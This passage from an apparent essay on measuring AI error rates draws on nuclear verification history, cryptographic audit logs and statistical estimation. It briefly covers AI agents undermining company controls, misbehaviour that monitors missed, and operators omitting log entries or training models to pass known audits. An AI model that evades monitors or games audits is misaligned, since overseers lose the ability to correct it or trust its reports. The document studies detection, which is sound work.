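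A test on a small sample can also fail a system that meets its promised error rate. Suppose a regulator requires an error rate below 1% and passes only operators with no errors in 299 decisions. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would satisfy the requirement but fail the test 78% of the time.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Random checks can find only what is on the list inspectors choose from. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones under inspection, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Even checking every declared item would not have uncovered the secret programme.

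Inspectors with much wider powers discovered Iraq's nuclear programme after the Gulf War. Even then, the IAEA reported in 1991, the Iraqis removed material from a site after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. Photographs of the removal helped convince the team that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret.

The IAEA concluded that it had to look for undeclared nuclear material and activities as well as declared ones, so in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access in the states that accept it. For example, inspectors can take environmental samples at a location they specify, whether or not the state has declared nuclear work there. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, while 47 had only the safeguards agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons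 Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

An AI operator could imitate Iraq by keeping an accurate log of most decisions and leaving out the embarrassing ones. Outcome data can help because a tribunal ruling or a complaint shows that a decision took place. If 5% of decisions were missing from the log, an auditor who looked up 59 randomly chosen people known to have received a decision would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance would be lower if the operator mainly left out people who were unlikely to complain.

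### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests from abroad

The American effort to measure Soviet nuclear tests is the closest parallel to estimating an AI system's error rate from outside. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the yield, or explosive power, of underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated each test's yield from seismic waves recorded in other countries.

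They relied mainly on P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth as sound travels through air. From the height of these waves, seismologists calculate a magnitude, which is related to the yield by

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The bias allows for differences between test sites in how well the rock transmits the waves. Washington kept its own constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a version for large explosions in Nevada:

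log(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens P waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites is cooler, so an explosion of the same size produces a higher magnitude there. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the Americans had already seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

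To apply the Nevada formula to a Soviet test, an analyst first subtracts the bias from the magnitude. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2, for which the formula gives these yields:

| Assumed bias | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

P waves alone cannot show which row is right, because a large explosion with a small bias can produce the same magnitude as a small explosion with a large bias. Similarly, many poorly recorded harms can produce the same count as a few well-recorded ones. Adding seismic stations reduces random error but does not change the bias.

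Surface waves mostly avoid the hot rock, and comparing them with P waves suggested a bias of 0.3 to 0.4, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet site, partly because of how long P waves took to arrive there.

### From a bias to an accusation

In 1977 the US government accepted that it needed a correction but chose 0.2, about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that its scientific advisers wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests could look like violations. By Evernden and Marsh's formula, if the true bias was 0.45, a test at the 150-kiloton limit would have appeared to be 308 kilotons.

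From 1981 to 1990, US administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Supporters of the charge thought the bias correction to yield estimates was already too generous. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration had used the correction to reclassify tests of about 300 kilotons as legal, and that later tests still appeared to exceed the limit by roughly a factor of two. Underestimating the bias could by itself account for a factor of two. But critics of the correction were right that the verdict depended on an assumption that could not be tested with P waves.

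Seismologists who used a larger bias found little sign of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment cites calculations by Lynn Sykes and colleagues for six of the largest tests at the Kazakh site. Using their own magnitude estimates and a bias of 0.35, Sykes and colleagues got yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Some estimates above the 150-kiloton limit are expected, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear slightly larger. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

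A state can exploit a bias that the other side has overlooked, but it can't choose which way a random error will go. Officials also treated random error as an opportunity to cheat. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, so that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test appearing to be 150 or less was only about one in 40, and the chance of two such tests both appearing legal was about one in 1,600 if their errors were independent.

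### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield.

One explosion of known yield is enough to estimate the bias. Suppose the cable shows that a Soviet test had a yield of 120 kilotons. The same test in Nevada would have a magnitude of 5.62, so if distant stations measured 6.02, the bias is 0.4. CORRTEX was supposedly accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 0.09 magnitude units, so one test could distinguish a bias of 0.2 from one of 0.4, and the accusations largely depended on that difference.

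On-site measurement also had errors. At the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the treaty limit of 150, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 from far away. The State Department said the test was legal. Given the factor of 1.3 uncertainty, all these figures are compatible with a yield below the limit.

The US government did not publish the yield of the Soviet explosion, although the Soviet government had given permission. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, which gave outsiders another check. A seismic array in Norway had recorded a different kind of wave from four of those tests, and estimates based on its readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. In February 1990 the US government dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.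 The Senate approved the treaty that September.

Calibration also improves estimates of earlier tests, because the geology has not changed. A short audit could likewise improve estimates of an AI system's past errors. Suppose a benefits agency lets an auditor check a random sample of one month's decisions, and the auditor estimates from it that about 2,000 refusals were wrong. If claimants overturned 100 of that month's refusals on appeal, appeals revealed 5% of the errors. At the same rate, an earlier month with 60 successful appeals would have had about 1,200 wrong refusals. But people's willingness to appeal, unlike geology, can change within months, so an auditor would have to repeat the calibration.

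### What an AI operator could provide

An operator could allow such an audit without revealing its model:

1. It numbers every decision and publishes each day's count, together with a cryptographic commitment to the files.
2. After publication, the auditor draws file numbers at random.
3. The operator hands over those files, and the auditor checks them against the commitment.
4. The auditor investigates each case to find out whether the decision was right.

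A commitment works like a sealed envelope. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must reveal nothing about its contents, and the operator must not be able to open it later to show different contents. The operator can combine the digital fingerprints of a million files into one short code, then prove that a particular file was among them by showing only about 20 other fingerprints.

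The operator must commit to its records before anyone draws the ones to check. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking how a company trained a model, uses this order. If the operator knew which records would be drawn, it could correct those and leave the rest. Daily commitments also prevent it from waiting to see who complains and then rewriting the records, much as mailbox declarations do at a fuel plant.

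A commitment doesn't guarantee that a file is accurate. An operator could record a false reason for a refusal and commit to it the same evening, just as an inspected state could seal an empty container. The auditor therefore has to compare the files with evidence from other sources, such as the letter the claimant received.

A commitment also doesn't prove that the count is complete. If everyone who received a decision also got a receipt with its number and fingerprint, any of them could check that the operator had included that decision in the count. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing chatbots, already has the provider send each user a commitment along with the answer, although for a different purpose.

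### Proposals for verifying AI

Most recent proposals would verify which model ran or how much computing power it used, and few would measure its effects on people. In IMMACULATE, the provider commits to a model, and an auditor poses as an ordinary user. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals their identity and demands proof that the promised model produced it. This could expose a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it would not show whether the promised model gives harmful answers.

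Full cryptographic proofs of this kind can take minutes per query for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. A single check is less likely to detect cheating, but repeated checks raise the chance of detection. If each had a 10% chance of detecting a substituted model, 29 independent checks would have a 95% chance.

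Sealed records of individual decisions would be more useful for estimating errors. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a record of each evaluation and adds it to a log that reveals any later change or deletion. An outsider can check that the agency used the approved model and instructions on the application as submitted, and that nobody altered the result. These checks don't show whether the application deserved its score, but a random sample of the records would give an auditor reliable files to investigate.

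*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes measuring a model's behaviour directly. Protected hardware would run a safety test and publish a signed result, without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the company. Users could later verify that they were using the tested model. The test would give an error rate on its own questions, which may differ from the rate in real use, and it wouldn't show how many people were harmed.

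Proposals for international agreements deal mostly with computing power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue receipts for the work they do. A developer could add up these receipts to show that it had not trained a model above an agreed size. Receipts could also show that certain safeguards were running while people used a model, but not whether those safeguards prevented harm.

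Measuring computation could still help to establish exposure, meaning the number of decisions a system has made. IAEA inspectors measure a research reactor's power because unexplained output can reveal secret production of nuclear material. Similarly, if an operator's chips did enough work for 1.2 million decisions but its log contained only one million, an auditor would have reason to look for another 200,000. The method suits large models in data centres better than a simple fraud-scoring program that can run on any office computer.

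*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how states could combine several verification methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. It concerns compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and use, not error rates. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. They also argue that similar methods could help governments regulate domestic companies.

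### Copied software, invisible errors and guarded secrets

Software is much easier to hide than a nuclear plant. A company can copy a model in minutes, run it on machines that inspectors don't know about, and change it the day after an audit. It may also prepare a special model for the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a procedure in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could train one that passes.

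Sampling decisions instead of testing models avoids much of the problem of undisclosed models. If the auditor draws files from the whole year, the error rate covers every model that made those decisions, including any the company never mentioned. A hidden copy matters only if its decisions are missing from the log, and the people who received those decisions may have letters or receipts to show that they were made.

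AI errors also lack a physical signature. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a wrongful refusal of benefits looks much like a correct one. Somebody has to investigate each sampled case, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when it re-examined its automated fraud findings. The auditor can also ask what happened to the people affected to estimate how often an error does harm, which cryptography can't show. But a random sample doesn't help when nobody can find out whether a decision was right, as with a detained defendant who might have reoffended if released.

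Secrecy is a harder obstacle. The files may contain medical histories or military intelligence, and *OVIG*, for one, does not keep the data private once there is a dispute. Arms control has dealt with similar conflicts by choosing measurements that reveal less and by restricting inspectors' access. Radiochemical analysis was the most accurate way to measure a nuclear test, but it could have exposed the weapon's design, so the two countries relied on seismic waves and cables. At uranium enrichment plants, IAEA inspectors may enter the most sensitive halls at short notice, but rules limit how often they go and what they do there.

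A military could let inspectors with security clearance draw files at random from its list of strikes, examine them on its premises, and publish only how many they checked and how many targets had been wrongly identified. Readers would still have to trust the inspectors and trust that the list was complete. Outside investigators could test its completeness by giving the inspectors the dates and coordinates of strikes they had documented and asking whether each one was on the list.

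## One deployment estimated by several methods

An auditor who can randomly sample an operator's files has little need for other methods. Most outsiders lack that access, at least at first, and must combine weaker evidence. The benefits case below and all its numbers are invented.

A closed system flags 100,000 benefit claims a year as fraud. The agency publishes that total and nothing else about the system. Outsiders want to know how many of the flags are wrong.

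### Appeals and two lists

Claimants appeal 8,000 of the flags and win 6,000 of those appeals. If the tribunal always decides correctly, 6,000 flags were wrong and 2,000 were right, but nobody has reviewed the other 92,000. The error rate, here the share of flags that are wrong, is therefore between 6% and 98%. If the unappealed flags were wrong no more often than the appealed ones, the upper limit falls to 75%.

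A charity knows of 900 wrongly flagged people and an ombudsman knows of 600. Both have checked their cases, and 30 people are on both lists. The two-list formula gives 900 × 600 ÷ 30, or 18,000 wrong flags, which is 18% of the total. Chapman's correction lowers this to about 17,467, with a 95% interval of roughly 11,700 to 23,300.

That interval assumes the lists are independent. Together they name 1,470 different people, so the simple estimate implies that 16,530 wrongly flagged people are on neither list. The odds ratio θ between the lists multiplies that second number:

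| θ | On neither list | Total wrong flags | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8,265 | 9,735 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 16,530 | 18,000 | 18% |
| 2 | 33,060 | 34,530 | 34.5% |

θ is probably above 1 if the charity sends some clients on to the ombudsman, and could be below 1 if it usually solves the problem itself. The appeals hardly help to choose between the rows. At least 6,000 flags were wrong and at most 98,000, which limits θ only to between about 0.27 and 5.8.

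### An audit of 300 files

Now suppose the agency lets an auditor investigate 300 randomly chosen flagged files. The auditor finds that 66 of the flags were wrong, an error rate of 22% with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 27%. The best estimate for the year is 22,000 wrong flags.

The audit also shows how far off the other sources were. For the lists to give 22,000, θ must be (22,000 − 1,470) ÷ 16,530, or about 1.24. This is rough because chance affected both the audit and the small overlap of 30 people, so θ could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9. About 27% of wrongly flagged people appealed and won, while fewer than 3% of correctly flagged people appealed at all.

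An analyst can use these results in a later year without a new audit. Suppose that the following year the agency again flags 100,000 claims. The charity's list has 1,000 names, the ombudsman's has 700, and they share 40. The simple formula gives 17,500. If θ is still 1.24, the total is

1,660 + 1.24 × 960 × 660 ÷ 40 ≈ 21,300

The correction removes the known bias, but the estimate is still imprecise. Allowing for chance in the audit and in both years' overlaps gives an interval of about 13,000 to 36,000. A new audit of only 50 files would be about as precise.

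Appeals give a better estimate here because there are more of them. If claimants win 5,800 appeals in the second year, and 27% of wrongly flagged people still appeal and win, there were about 21,300 wrong flags, with an interval of 17,100 to 26,100. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the audit.

Both corrections fail if people's behaviour changes. Suppose the charity starts referring more clients to the ombudsman, and the overlap in the second year is 80 instead of 40. The corrected list estimate would fall to about 10,500, even though the system was no more accurate. The estimate from appeals would stay at 21,300, and the gap would be a good reason to pay for another audit. Agreement between the two estimates is less informative, because both depend on the same 300 files.

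### Putting the sources into one model

Epidemiologists often have several incomplete sources on the same disease, such as surveys, clinic records and death registers. In evidence synthesis, they combine them in one statistical model, for instance to estimate how many people have undiagnosed HIV. Mengesha and colleagues borrowed from epidemiology to estimate AI harms. In their simulations, the total number of harms can never fall below the number already recorded in incident databases.

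The analyst begins with a prior for each unknown quantity, which is a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before looking at the data. Each source then gets a likelihood, the probability of seeing what it recorded if the unknown quantities had particular values. Multiplying the priors and likelihoods gives the posterior, the distribution that remains after taking all the evidence into account. If e is the error rate,

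posterior for e and θ ∝ prior for e × prior for θ × likelihood of the appeals × likelihood of the overlap × likelihood of the audit

In the benefits case, the prior for e could be uniform from 0% to 100%. The prior for θ might have a median of 1.4 and a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.8, since the charity refers some clients to the ombudsman. The likelihood of the appeals is zero if e is below 6% or above 98%, and constant in between. The likelihood of the overlap is the probability that the lists would share exactly 30 names, given e and θ. The likelihood of the audit is proportional to e^66 × (1 − e)^234, because 66 files were wrong and 234 were right.

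Repeating the calculation with different priors for θ is a sensitivity analysis. The figures before the audit are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Prior for θ: median and 95% range | Error rate before the audit | Error rate after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5–2) | 20% (10%–45%) | 22% |
| 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | 30% (15%–60%) | 22% |
| 2 (1–4) | 40% (20%–80%) | 23% |

Before the audit, the choice of prior could double the estimate, and longer lists would not solve this. In the middle row, the interval would still be about 15% to 55% even with no chance variation in the overlap. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that analysts have no default identifying assumption. A prior for θ is a weaker version of such an assumption, and the analyst has to justify it using what is known about how the charity and the ombudsman find their cases.

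After the audit, the auditor's mistakes affect the estimate much more than the prior for θ does. If the auditor misjudged 10% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones, the true error rate would be 20%. If the auditor misjudged 10% of both, it would be 15%. A full model therefore also needs priors for these two misjudgment rates, preferably based on a second reviewer's recheck of some of the files.

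Combining sources can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the audit had found only five wrong flags in 300, or 1.7%. That is hard to reconcile with 6,000 successful appeals, so either the tribunal was overturning correct flags or the sample wasn't random. The model would still return an error rate just above 6%, the lowest value it allows, with no sign of the conflict. An analyst should compare what each source implies separately before combining them.

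Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that each source adds new evidence. If the ombudsman had copied ten of the 30 shared names from the charity, the model would count each of those matches as two independent discoveries unless the analyst removed them or accounted for the copying in θ.

### Which disclosures would help most

We can use the same case to compare how useful different disclosures are. The second and third rows of this table show slightly different versions of the case, in which outsiders lack a fact they had before.

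| Disclosure | Error rate without it | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 300 flagged files | 15%–60% | 18%–27% |
| The number of flags, if outsiders knew only that it was between 50,000 and 200,000 | 9%–36% | 18% |
| A record of which flags came from the AI, if staff had raised 40% of them | 0%–37% | 19%–32% |

The random sample comes first because it measures the error rate directly, without assumptions about who appeals or complains. It works even if the total number of flags is secret.

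The number of decisions comes second. The range in that row reflects only the missing total and takes the 18,000 from the lists as given, so the real uncertainty would be larger. A total contains no personal data and costs almost nothing to publish, so it is the easiest disclosure to demand. But Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders rarely know how many decisions are automated or how many people use a given system.

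A record of which decisions used AI is of little use without one of the other two. In the last row, a sample of 300 flags would include about 180 from the AI and 120 from staff. Without the record, all 66 wrong flags might have come from the AI, or none. With it, the auditor might find that 45 of the AI's 180 flags, or 25%, were wrong.

This order suits a benefits agency, where the system makes most of the decisions. In a military campaign, the record of AI use might come first, because investigators can sometimes survey strike sites themselves.

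### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 two AI developers gave outside evaluators access that no analyst of outcome data has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

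A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts, and says this access is "not comparable" to what employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

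All of these evaluators can publish, within limits:

| Evaluator | Company | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees tell it |
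| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The Apollo terms come from its announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than the earlier ones, under which Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of its August report altogether, though it didn't remove anything (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

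METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result under the new terms, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's White (2026) summarised the findings in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

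White refused to give the committee the full report but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Evaluators with this access can investigate incidents that harm no one. If a monitor stops an AI agent before it deletes a company's files, there is no victim, complaint or news report for an outsider to count. Apollo plans to examine whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to undermine the company's controls, whether the models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Evaluators can also study a model before its release, when there is no outcome data yet. In the benefits case, someone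 with comparable access could find out whether the agency already knew that 22% of its flags were wrong, and whether a planned update would make fewer mistakes.

METR's planned work at OpenAI is the closest to the audit of 300 files. According to the plans Mowshowitz quotes, METR will sample records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. If METR drew those records at random, it could estimate how often the model misbehaved in that run. A count of records checked and failures found would also be easier to publish than the evidence Anthropic removed, because a count reveals little about how a company builds its models.

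But such a rate would describe the model's behaviour in training, and the evaluators would still need outcome data to learn what happened to people after its release. A developer's logs may show that a model wrongly flagged a claim as fraudulent, but not whether the agency stopped the payments or the claimant lost their home. The agency, insurer or army that uses the model holds some records of these outcomes, and these agreements don't give evaluators access to them.
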